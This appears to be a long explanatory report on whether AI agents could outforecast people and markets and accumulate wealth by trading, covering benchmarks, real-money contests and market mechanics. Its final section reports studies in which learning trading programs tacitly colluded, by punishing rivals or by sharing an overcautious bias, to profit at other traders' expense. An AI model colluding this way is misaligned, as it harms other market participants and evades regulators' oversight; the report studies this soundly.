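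Better forecasters may also bet less than the calculation assumes, because other traders' mistakes create risk, as in De Long and colleagues' 1990 model of noise traders. Dumas, Kurshev and Uppal (2007), in *Equilibrium Portfolio Strategies in the Presence of Sentiment Risk and Excess Volatility*, modelled a market in which an overconfident group overreacts to a public signal that carries no information, and keeps swinging between too much optimism and too much pessimism. The other group processes information correctly and could profit from these swings, but the risk deters it. Unless these investors are very optimistic about growth, they hold fewer shares than they would in a market without the overconfident group, even if that group is very small. Dumas and colleagues conclude that the excessive price swings may last a long time.

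### Wealth that nobody bets

Much of people's wealth is in homes, pensions and private businesses, and the owners seldom bet it on a forecast. A family that is wrong about future house prices loses nothing to a better forecaster while it stays in its house. Pension savers may have no say in individual trades, and if their fund tracks an index, it accepts market prices, so better forecasters can win nothing from it. Poorer households own so few shares that stock traders could win very little from them directly.

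Suppose AI agents own 1% of all wealth, and people bet a fifth of theirs on forecasts and never bet the rest. Even if the agents won all the wealth that people bet, they would own only about 21% of the total. To own more, they would need to save more than people do, earn higher returns on other investments, or persuade people to bet more.

People who kept refilling their trading accounts from their other wealth could keep losing money, but much more slowly than if they invested everything. Late in the rain market, the accurate trader holds nearly all the wealth and the rain contract costs the correct 60 cents. A trader who believes the chance of rain is 0.5 and invests all their wealth each day typically loses half of it in about 34 days. If they invest only a tenth each day and keep the rest in cash, losing half takes about 3,300 days.

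When the price is already correct, even a foolish bet breaks even on average. The trader loses only because swings in wealth reduce long-run growth, and this reduction is roughly proportional to the square of the stake. Cutting the stake to a tenth therefore makes the loss about 100 times slower.

The wealth that people don't bet slows an agent much less at the start than later. While the agent is small, its growth depends on how wrong the price is and how much of its own money it can bet, and it needs only a few people to take the other side of its bets. An AI fund could therefore grow very fast for several years, then slow down once it had won much of the money that people were willing to bet.

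### When people learn before they lose

The calculations so far assume that the losing side never changes its beliefs. Blume and Easley point out that people may learn from each other faster than they trade. In the housing market in Ithaca, New York, for example, sales are so infrequent that opinions may spread through the town before much wealth changes hands. They expect the reverse in large financial markets, where trading is fast and learning may be much slower, so selection should matter more there than in housing.

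*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality* (2026), a comment on the simulation by Bouchaud and Farmer, shows how quickly learning can stop the transfer of wealth. People in the simulation kept betting because everyone thought the market price was wrong, but they soon had little left to disagree about. Everyone saw the same signal and updated by the same rule, so the difference between any two people's opinions shrank by about 2% a week. The standard deviation of opinions was 20 percentage points among people who had been in the market for less than a year, and 0.04 points among those who had been there for five to 20 years.

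Nearly all the differences in wealth therefore arose in the first few years, and people's relative wealth stayed the same afterwards. Bouchaud and Farmer's explanation was that good forecasters die before they can profit from their accuracy. The comment suggests that living longer wouldn't have helped them much, because they had nobody left to bet against.

People might similarly start to use AI forecasts themselves. Suppose this takes five years, and until then an agent has a 51% chance of winning each bet at even odds. With one bet a day, its share of the wealth would typically rise from 1% to only about 1.3%. With 100 independent bets a day, it would win nearly everything people had at stake in less than five years.

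## Whether AI systems forecast better than people and markets

An AI system could forecast better than most people and still gain nothing from trading, because the market price may be just as accurate. Tests of AI forecasting use ordinary people, the best human forecasters or market prices as the benchmark, but only the comparison with market prices directly helps show whether a system could profit by trading.

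### How forecasts are scored

Most tests use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a 70% forecast for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores log 0.7 ≈ −0.36, and higher scores are better. Under either rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

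The two scores can rank forecasters differently. In the earlier example, an event has a 1% chance, and one trader puts it at 5% and another at 0.01%. Suppose there are 100 such events and one happens.

| | Trader who says 5% | Trader who says 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0115 | 0.0100 |
| Average logarithmic score (higher is better) | −0.081 | −0.092 |

The trader who says 0.01% has the better Brier score, but the other trader has the better logarithmic score and would end up about three times as rich. Wealth in the basic market depends on the probabilities that traders gave to what happened, so the logarithm of their final wealth ratio exactly equals the total difference in their logarithmic scores. A single forecast can add at most 1 to a total Brier score, but the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

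When events are far from certain, the two scores usually rank forecasters the same way, and a small gap in Brier scores can mean a large gap in wealth. In the rain market, trader A had an expected Brier score of 0.24 and trader B had 0.25, yet A typically became 7.5 times as rich as B within 100 days.

### Tests on past events

Researchers can test an AI system quickly by asking it about events that have already happened. But the system may have learned the outcome from its training data or may come across it while searching the web, a problem called leakage. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. A harmless-looking search for analysis of Google's share price might return an article that states the answer.

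Telling the search engine to return only older pages doesn't reliably prevent this. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved search results while events were still undecided, then repeated the searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, using the search services' own date filters. Depending on the service, the new results all but revealed the outcome of 43% to 92% of the questions. Many pages had no date, and a game preview could keep its old date after someone had replaced the text with the final score. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got a Brier score of 0.080 with the leakiest results and 0.224 with the results saved before the events.

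Leakage isn't always this severe. Alur and colleagues at the hedge fund Bridgewater estimated that about 1.65% of their system's search results leaked information. When they replaced its forecasts with 50% on every heavily affected question, its Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. But they relied on an AI judge to find the leaks, and it missed 9 of 25 in a sample they checked by hand.

According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the online forecasting platform Metaculus doesn't accept tests on past events as conclusive evidence that AI matches the best human forecasters. In these tests, the AI may have already seen the published outcome. Forecasts made before the event avoid this problem.

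### AI against people

AI systems overtook ordinary people first. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that regularly adds questions about future events. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year as AI models passed it.

The same report compared AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, while the superforecasters had 0.081. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. Alur and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Bridgewater's system had already caught up, scoring 0.108 to the superforecasters' 0.111 on 498 questions, but they tested it on past events.

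In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. The forecasts were live, but the comparison is weaker because the superforecasters made theirs in July 2024 and the AI systems mostly answered later questions, so the institute had to adjust statistically for how hard each set was.

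Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, while these superforecasters had worked largely alone. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus avoids this weakness by giving both sides the same new questions. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") with a team of the AI forecasting programs ("bots") that did best on other questions. The table combines earlier results from *AI forecasting in 2026* with results from Metaculus's spring analysis and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. A negative score means the Pros did better.

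| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

On yes-or-no questions, these numbers are differences in logarithmic scores multiplied by 100, so they convert directly into changes in relative wealth. If the teams had bet against each other in the basic market, the bots' wealth relative to the Pros' would have fallen by about 18% on a typical question in April–June 2025, and by about 0.3% by summer 2026.

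In spring 2026, the two teams answered the same 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and the bots couldn't see the Pros' answers. The Pro team did better on 64% of the questions, but the bot team won many of the others by larger margins. Nine of the ten individual Pros beat every individual bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer.

AI systems also do well in open contests. They held five of the top ten places, including first, partway through the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI now equals or beats top humans on standard questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind specialised systems. Alexander is less sure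 about conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, where experts still think top superforecasters are better.

### AI against the market price

An AI system that forecasts as well as a group of people may still forecast worse than a market. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of many language models had about twice the market's Brier score (lower is better). It points out that people on a forecasting panel answer once and separately, while traders choose markets they know about, bet repeatedly, and react to news and to each other.

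The table shows tests that compared AI forecasts with market prices and reported Brier scores. The last column shows results for the AI forecast combined with the price.

| Test | AI | Price | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues: 76 ForecastBench questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Alur and colleagues: 322 markets that closed in April–May 2025 | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| Alur and colleagues: 64 live markets, August 2025 | 0.100 | 0.111 | – |
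| Tao and colleagues: 144 questions, September 2026 (average of four models) | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.179 |

In the first test, Bridgewater's system was given the market price. Without the price, the system scored 0.085, which was still better than the price alone, but the test covered only 76 past events. The second test covered busier markets on politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each market. The price was more accurate than the AI in that test, but a mix of about one third AI and two thirds price was more accurate than either. The system in the live test had no access to prices and was slightly more accurate than they were, though the sample was too small to rule out luck.

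Tao and colleagues tested four models on questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, two large prediction markets, without showing them the prices. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 0.217. Over the full two weeks of forecasts, all four did significantly worse than the market price. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which was released after the questions had settled, scored 0.208 using the same saved evidence.

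Whether mixing helps depends on how much the AI and the price disagree. If a mix puts a weight of *w* on the AI forecast, its Brier score is

*w* × (AI's score) + (1 − *w*) × (price's score) − *w*(1 − *w*) × *D*,

where *D* is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. The last term is the benefit from errors that cancel out. Giving the AI a small weight improves on the price only if the AI's score is worse by less than *D*.

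In the second Bridgewater test, the AI's score was worse by 0.015, and the reported scores imply that *D* was about 0.045. The AI therefore added information even though it was less accurate overall. In the test by Tao and colleagues, the gap was 0.043, larger than the *D* of about 0.034, so giving the models' average any weight would not have helped.

The Bridgewater system chose its own searches, followed up on what it found and combined ten separate attempts at each question, which could explain the difference. The four models in the 2026 test could read only extracts from a fixed set of searches, and they included smaller models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The test therefore doesn't show that the strongest AI systems of late 2026 would forecast worse than market prices.

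Missing information seems to have hurt the models more than poor reasoning did. On standard sports bets, they came within 0.004 of the market's Brier score, and nearly all of their overall gap with the market came from other questions. Tao and colleagues used an AI judge to examine the forecasts that trailed the market price most, and it attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while the market price implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. Changing the search service changed Gemini's score by up to 0.043, compared with a difference of 0.027 between the best and worst of the four models.

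Overconfidence also matters, especially for wealth. When Claude Sonnet 5 gave events a probability of about 5%, they happened 38% of the time. In the basic market, the wealth of a trader betting on such forecasts would typically fall with each bet by about 40% relative to an accurate trader's.

ForecastBench shows its participants a market price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from August, examined 527 sets of forecasts, nearly all by AI, and found 442 significantly less accurate than the market. None were significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The test models run by the institute behind ForecastBench scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price, so their changes to it made their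 forecasts less accurate overall.

This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the benchmark shows forecasters a price that is ten days old but compares their forecasts with the latest one. Without the correction, Cassi's system still beat the latest price by 0.022 Brier points (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). Dominus considers it fair to ignore the correction for these two because other people had already singled them out. But the institute had singled out Cassi because it led the same leaderboard, so its score could still be partly luck. Some of the questions also come from Manifold, where people bet play money, and Metaculus, where they don't bet at all, so beating those forecasts is different from beating a price set by people risking real money.

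The *Financial Times* compared AI, superforecasters and the market on US interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI did as well as the market but relied heavily on measures of market expectations. A system can match the market this way without having any information the market lacks.

An AI system that beat a busy, well-calibrated market would probably do so by only a small margin, which *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates at about 0.01 to 0.03 Brier points. If the system's forecasts typically differed from the market price by 18 percentage points, as the models' average did in the 2026 test, researchers would need roughly 1,000 independent questions to tell an advantage of 0.01 from luck.

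### Mistakes that many models share

If AI systems make different mistakes, averaging their forecasts cancels some of them out. Averaging ten attempts by Bridgewater's system improved its Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.118 to 0.114. Most of the benefit came from the first few attempts, because averaging can't remove a mistake that every attempt shares.

Different companies' models also share mistakes. In the test by Tao and colleagues, the average of the four models' forecasts was no more accurate than the best model's. The scores imply that each model typically differed from the group's average by only about 8 percentage points, while that average differed from the market price by about 18. Before Norway's central bank decided on interest rates in September 2026, all four models lowered their estimates of the chance of a rise while repeatedly noting softer inflation. The market's estimate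 went up, and the bank raised rates.

The models used the same search results, which probably made them agree more. The four search services returned largely different pages, so agents that used different services might make more varied mistakes than agents that all used the same popular one.

The Metaculus tournaments suggest that weaker bots share mistakes too. In spring 2026, the best bot scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. If the weaker bots' errors had been independent, many would have cancelled out in a group that large. One likely shared error is excessive caution, since Alur and colleagues found that language models often give answers too close to 50%. They improved their system's score by pushing its forecasts away from 50%, which averaging alone couldn't do.

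Agents that share a mistake and have enough money push the price towards their belief, which makes it more profitable to bet against them. People can take the other side of those bets only if they don't make the same mistake. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. AI then solved one. Anyone able to bet on this at that price would have got back 20 times their stake.

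## Whether better AI forecasts become trading profits

By the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasting programs were about as accurate as professional forecasters, yet language models that traded with real money in public tests mostly lost money. To profit, a trader has to forecast well, but it also has to find prices that are wrong by more than the cost of trading, stake a sensible amount on each bet, and find people who keep taking the other side of its trades.

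### Tests with real money

In October 2025, the AI company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the first season of a contest called Alpha Arena. Nof1 describes the rules in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Every two or three minutes, each model received recent prices, trading volumes and other market figures for six cryptocurrencies. It could bet that a coin would rise or fall, keep or close an existing bet, and borrow to make a bet larger. All six models had the same instructions, and no human intervened. The models couldn't read the news or look back at their earlier decisions.

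After 17 days of crypto trading, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 had gained 5%. Losses were 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 45% for Grok 4, 57% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63% for GPT-5. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, Qwen3-Max made a profit of $2,232 after paying $1,654 in fees, so fees took more than two fifths of its profit before fees. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, but it would have lost over $4,300 even without fees.

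Overtrading had been worse in the trial runs. The models took many small gains that fees wiped out, so Nof1 rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer, larger bets and require a plan for closing each one. Minor details also mattered. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, even though the instructions explained the order. Alpha Arena therefore tested each model together with Nof1's instructions, and different instructions might have changed the results.

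A second season ran in November and December 2025. ThinkAdvisor (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg story, reports that eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks in four parallel contests, each starting with $10,000 per contest. Together they lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 accounts made a profit. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20, the best performer, gained 35% in the contest where models could see their rivals' results and 12% over all four. Grok made 158 trades in its best contest, while Qwen, which had won the first season with 43 trades, made 1,418 under the same instructions.

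Prediction markets are a more direct test of forecasting, because each contract pays according to whether an event happens. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days. They could search the web and keep notes. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money, and those that did more research did no better. During the last month of the experiment, the same models also traded on Polymarket, where they could choose from every market instead of a fixed list. They lost an average of only about 1% there, but one never traded and another made just 18 trades.

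Zhang and colleagues valued each contract at the price a buyer was currently offering, which accounts for part of the recorded loss. A model that bought at 50 cents when the best offer from a buyer was 48 cents immediately had a 4% loss on paper. Gaps of two to five cents are common in these markets.

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a test in which ten models, each starting with $100,000, traded currencies, precious metals and a stock index at live prices for six weeks from April 2026. Returns ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek, which had come second in the first season of Alpha Arena. DeepSeek was one of three models that made more than 1,000 trades in the HKU test. The models that did best in the school's earlier reasoning tests were not always the best traders.

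The largest test, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), followed 3,505 accounts that members of the public had funded with real cryptocurrency. The same Qwen model ran all of them for 21 days in early 2026, trading 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes. Only 16% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account kept 49% of its value. Each purchase or sale cost 2.3%, so an account that bought and sold with all its money 15 times would have lost half of it in fees alone. Users withdrew 92% of the total they had deposited, which suggests that larger accounts lost much less than the median one.

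### Skill and luck in short contests

None of these contests can show which model trades best. Suppose a coin's price typically moves 3% a day, and a trader with no skill always holds bets worth five times its account. Its account would then typically move about 15% a day. Over 17 days, luck alone would typically move it around 60% up or down, which is about as wide as the range of results in the first season of Alpha Arena.

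The closing date greatly affected the results of the season's two winners, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek. Protos reports that both had doubled their money by October 27. In the remaining week, Qwen3-Max lost nearly 40% of its balance and DeepSeek lost almost half.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six models in three past market periods and found that a single year-long run was too short to tell most of them apart. Beta is the return an investor earns from exposure to the market as a whole. Someone with 60% of their money in shares gains about 6% when the market rises by 10%, without any skill. Alpha is any return beyond that. Some of the agents outperformed an index fund, but the study attributes their returns to beta, not alpha.

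A simple rule that followed recent price trends made more money than any agent in that study. The agents earned as much without news headlines as with them, apparently because they picked the right kind of news but acted on it too late to profit. The study hid names and dates to stop the agents from recognising the period. Some clues remained, but recognising the period would have helped the agents, so it can't explain why they did so poorly.

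*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while an S&P 500 index fund gained 14.4%. The system was designed to use language models as analysts, but the account ran on fixed fallback rules during those months, so the result provides little evidence about language models. The account also had larger temporary losses than the index fund, so some of the extra return may have been a reward for taking more risk.

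Most of these tests used models that companies have since replaced. In June 2026, Barton and colleagues tested a newer one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and two other models by asking what each would do in 416 situations that trading agents had faced. The models' decisions were almost equally good, and the small differences could easily have been due to chance. Claude Fable 5 cost $204 to run, compared with $8 for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus. Better general ability doesn't seem to have helped with this kind of short-term trading, though the test covered only seven days of market data and the models' decisions didn't affect the situations they faced later.

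The evidence that general-purpose models don't make money by themselves is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of them, because the losses recur across different markets. ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle counted 11 contests between AI traders. At least one model made a profit in each contest, but the median model did so in only two. *LiveOption* (2026) found that typical returns were negative in every options-trading task it set. An agent that forecast quite well could still have losses like these because of fees, bad timing or poor risk control.

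Barton and colleagues tried to separate these causes in a later group of agents, which traded mostly simulated money at live prices. Agents borrowed about as much to bet on volatile markets as on calm ones, even though prices moved nearly six times as much in the most volatile group of markets. If the expected gain is the same, the stake under the Kelly rule should be about 30 times smaller when prices move that much more. Closing every bet automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points. But none of the 16 closing rules the researchers tested would have made the agents profitable, so poor risk control wasn't the only problem. The agents also had no detectable ability to predict which way prices would move.

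### Who profits in prediction markets

Some automated traders make a lot of money. A Bloomberg analysis of every Polymarket account active since the start of 2025, carried by The Edge Singapore in April 2026, found that most of the winners' profits went to a tiny group of accounts that looked like bots, while everyone else lost a combined $131 million. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* adds that bots made up 5% of accounts and 75% of trading volume. Volume is a poor guide to profit, though, because a program can trade the same money many times a day.

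*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all gains. Finance Magnates' article on the same research, *Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less Than Trading the Odds*, reports that 69% of accounts lost money. That figure alone doesn't show that most people forecast badly. Someone who buys contracts at ten cents on events with a 10% chance will lose nine times out of ten but break even on average before fees.

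How people traded mattered a great deal. Successful traders tended to post limit orders, which are standing offers to buy or sell at a stated price, while unsuccessful ones tended to accept existing offers. A trader who offers to buy a contract at 49 cents and sell it at 51 cents makes two cents if others accept both offers, whatever happens to the event. Traders who do this continuously are called market makers, and they earn money mainly for being available to trade.

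Forecasting still matters to a market maker. If news raises the chance of the event to 60%, anyone who hears it first can buy at 51 cents before the market maker withdraws the offer. A program that reads the news and changes its prices within a second loses less to these buyers. But this depends more on getting the latest news quickly than on having a good estimate of what will happen next year.

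Arbitrage requires even less forecasting. If a contract that pays $1 when a candidate wins costs 47 cents and one that pays $1 when the candidate loses costs 51 cents, anyone can buy both for 98 cents and collect a dollar. Before fees, the two-cent profit is certain, and it goes to whoever notices the opportunity first. DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to 'bot-like' bettors* describes a study that put arbitrage profits on Polymarket at $40 million in a year, with the largest accounts again appearing to be bots.

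The prices are fairly accurate. Finance Magnates reports that contracts costing 35 cents have paid out about 35% of the time. An ordinary user who trades at such prices loses, on average, roughly the fees plus the gap between buying and selling prices. Kalshi's users face similar opponents. *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026) describes how the exchange recruits quantitative trading firms and hedge funds as market makers. *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (Roosevelt Institute, 2026) concludes that ordinary users there often lose more than they would in traditional gambling.

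So wealth is already moving from people to programs in these markets, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from better forecasting. The programs don't need anything people would now call AI, since a few lines of code can find two prices that add up to less than a dollar. Akey and colleagues also found that a good month only modestly predicted another good month, and that even this might reflect which traders stayed in their sample.

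It is hard to profit by copying successful traders. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) finds that profits from imitating successful Polymarket accounts depend on trading costs, the size of each bet and whether a few large payoffs produced most of the gains. An imitator who buys a minute later often pays more because the original purchase has raised the price.

### Funds and trading firms

Some investors became very rich using statistical models long before language models existed. The best-known example is Medallion, a fund run by Renaissance Technologies. In a 2019 book on the company, the journalist Gregory Zuckerman put the fund's average return at about 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018. At that rate, $10 billion would grow to about $1.6 trillion in ten years. But Renaissance closed the fund to outside investors and paid out profits to keep it at around $10 billion, because its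 strategies would not have worked as well with more money.

Medallion shows that a better forecaster can beat the market for decades without taking it over. It is also an extreme case, and people know about it because it did so well. Funds that used similar methods and failed have attracted much less attention.

Financial firms now use language models widely, but mostly to assist staff. ThinkAdvisor reports that the models summarise news, draft memos and detect fraud, while humans usually approve trades. Jay Azhang, the founder of Nof1, said language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need elaborate software and data around them. Nof1 plans to sell a system for building trading agents, so Azhang has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the contest results support it.

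Models seem to do better on narrower tasks. Intelligent Alpha, a firm whose fund relies on language models, tests how well they predict whether company earnings will come in above or below analysts' estimates. ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. But if 65% of companies beat their estimates, someone who always predicted a beat would be right almost as often. The share price may also already reflect the information the model used.

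Public contests may make AI traders look worse than they are. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, thinks the same agents would do better inside a leading hedge fund, with its private research and cheaper trading. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* describes public results so far as "indistinguishable from random", but, as its title suggests, someone whose agent makes money has a strong reason to keep quiet, since publicity would attract imitators. The absence of public successes is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in a field like mathematics, where people publish what works.

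In late 2026, practitioners advised giving agents a limited job. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, published in November, recommends that an agent's funders supply the profitable idea and let the agent carry it out. A trader writing for Interactive Brokers begins by asking who is losing money on the other side of a trade and why they will keep losing it. Some large funds, for instance, have rules that force them to sell certain assets at bad prices. A model can test thousands of patterns in past data without answering that question, and many of those patterns will be coincidences.

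### Costs, capacity and rivals

Trading costs can turn an accurate forecast into a loss. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) gives Kalshi's fee for accepting an existing offer as

7% × price × (1 − price),

which is 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. The trader from earlier examples, who knows that an event has a 51% chance and can buy at 50 cents, would pay 51.75 cents including the fee and lose 0.75 cents per contract on average. If the true chance were 53%, the trader would still make a profit, but their wealth would grow only about a sixth as fast as it would without the fee. If the cheapest offer were 51 cents, nearly all of the remaining growth would disappear.

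The fee for a limit order is a quarter as large. But the trader gets a bet only when somebody else takes the other side, and sometimes that person knows more.

A large trader also changes the price. Suppose a share costs $100 and a trader correctly forecasts that it will soon be worth $112. Every 1,000 shares that anyone buys raise the price by $1, and everyone pays the final price. The trader earns the most by buying 6,000 shares, which raises the price to $106 and yields a profit of 6,000 × $6 = $36,000. Buying 8,000, for example, would leave a gain of only $4 a share, or $32,000 in total.

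That limit doesn't depend on how much money the trader has. The 6,000 shares cost $636,000, so a trader with $1 million can afford them all and increases its wealth by 3.6%. A trader with $1 billion who makes the same trade increases its wealth by 0.0036%. To keep growing at the same rate, the richer trader would need to find 1,000 such opportunities for every one that the poorer trader found. The basic theorems leave out this limit, which would make the wealth of an AI agent with a real advantage grow at a slower rate as the agent got richer, even if people kept betting against it.

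Rivals with the same forecast reduce the profit further. The table shows this effect in the example when several traders know that the share will be worth $112 and each buys the most profitable amount given what the others buy.

| Informed traders | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit for each | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | $106.00 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | $108.00 | $16,000 | $32,000 |
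| 10 | 1,091 | $110.91 | $1,190 | $11,900 |
| 100 | 119 | $111.88 | $14 | $1,410 |

With 100 informed traders, the price is almost exactly right and the traders earn very little from their information. A model that many companies can rent would tend to produce this result. Even if its forecasts were far better than any human's, most of the benefit would go to people who rely on accurate prices. Ten copies working for a single owner could instead agree to buy 6,000 shares in total and earn the full $36,000.

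In the memecoin test, agents with the same model crowded into the same bet. Barton and colleagues found that 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin within one hour, and that the agents' holdings became more alike over the three weeks. Unlike the traders in the table, these agents had no reliable forecast, so their buying raised the price for one another without making it more accurate.

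In economists' standard account, a skilled trader funded by outside investors keeps the gain from that skill. In a 2004 model by Jonathan Berk and Richard Green, investors move money to the fund managers with the best past returns, but each manager's advantage shrinks as the fund grows. Suppose a manager charges a 1% fee and can beat an index fund by five percentage points a year with very little money, but loses one point of that advantage for every $100 million in the fund. Investors keep adding money until the fund reaches $400 million. At that size, the manager's remaining one-point advantage equals the fee, so investors earn no more than they would in the index fund.

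The investors now earn the same as they would in an index fund, and the manager collects $4 million a year. The manager keeps the gain because skill is scarcer than investors' money. An ordinary return after fees therefore doesn't prove that the manager lacks skill.

If AI forecasting skill became equally scarce, because one company had a much better model and kept it to itself, that company could collect the gain in the manager's place. People who invested their savings through it would do no better than in an index fund. If many companies had similar models, competition would push down the fees they could charge.

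### When learning traders meet

An AI trader that learns by trial and error can do well when it trades alone but worse when it trades alongside others. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, simulated such traders in a market based on data for ten US stocks. The programs began with no knowledge of how prices behaved and learned by trading. Their orders moved prices, as in the example above. The researchers compared them with ideal traders who had the same public information but already knew exactly how the market worked.

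The programs learned the right general lessons. They bought more when public information pointed to a higher return, and a program with more money invested a smaller fraction of it, because its orders moved the price more. They also made prices more accurate. But as the number of programs grew, their profits fell further below those of the ideal traders.

Gufler and colleagues trace this to how the programs learn. To find out what works, a program has to try actions before it has evidence that they are good. These experimental orders move the price for reasons unrelated to the company, and other programs learning from that price can't separate this noise from the effects of their own orders. As a result, they trade too aggressively when they have many rivals. A program tested alone on historical prices wouldn't face this problem, so such tests can exaggerate how much AI traders will earn.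 The effect could be weaker for language models, which start with knowledge of markets and may need less experimentation.

Learning programs can also earn higher profits than competition would allow. Gufler and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which simple learning programs with private information came to collude, although nobody had told them to and they couldn't communicate.

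In the example with two informed traders, each buys 4,000 shares and earns $16,000 if they compete. If each buys only 3,000, the price stops at $106 and each earns $18,000. But either could cheat by buying 4,500 shares while the other bought 3,000. The cheater would then earn $20,250 and the other $13,500.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which programs can avoid cheating each other. In one, each program limits its trading as long as the price suggests that the other is doing the same, and trades heavily for a while if the price moves too far. Cheating in the example gains $2,250 once but costs $2,000 in every later round in which the two compete, so the cheat is worse off after two rounds of punishment.

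The other way is for the programs to learn a bias that makes them too cautious, which involves no threat. A program might, for example, trade heavily a few times, lose money through bad luck, and rarely try it again. If its rivals learn the same mistaken lesson, they all hold back and all earn more at other traders' expense. Regulators could find this hard to deal with, because the programs would have neither an agreement nor a strategy of punishing rivals.

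The two studies don't contradict each other, because Gufler and colleagues deliberately prevented collusion by not letting their programs respond to past trades. Both used simulated markets, and neither shows how often real trading programs collude. With many rivals, cheating would usually be harder to detect and more profitable, which should make the trigger strategy less stable. The shared bias doesn't depend on detecting cheating, so it might survive in a larger group if the programs all learned the same way.

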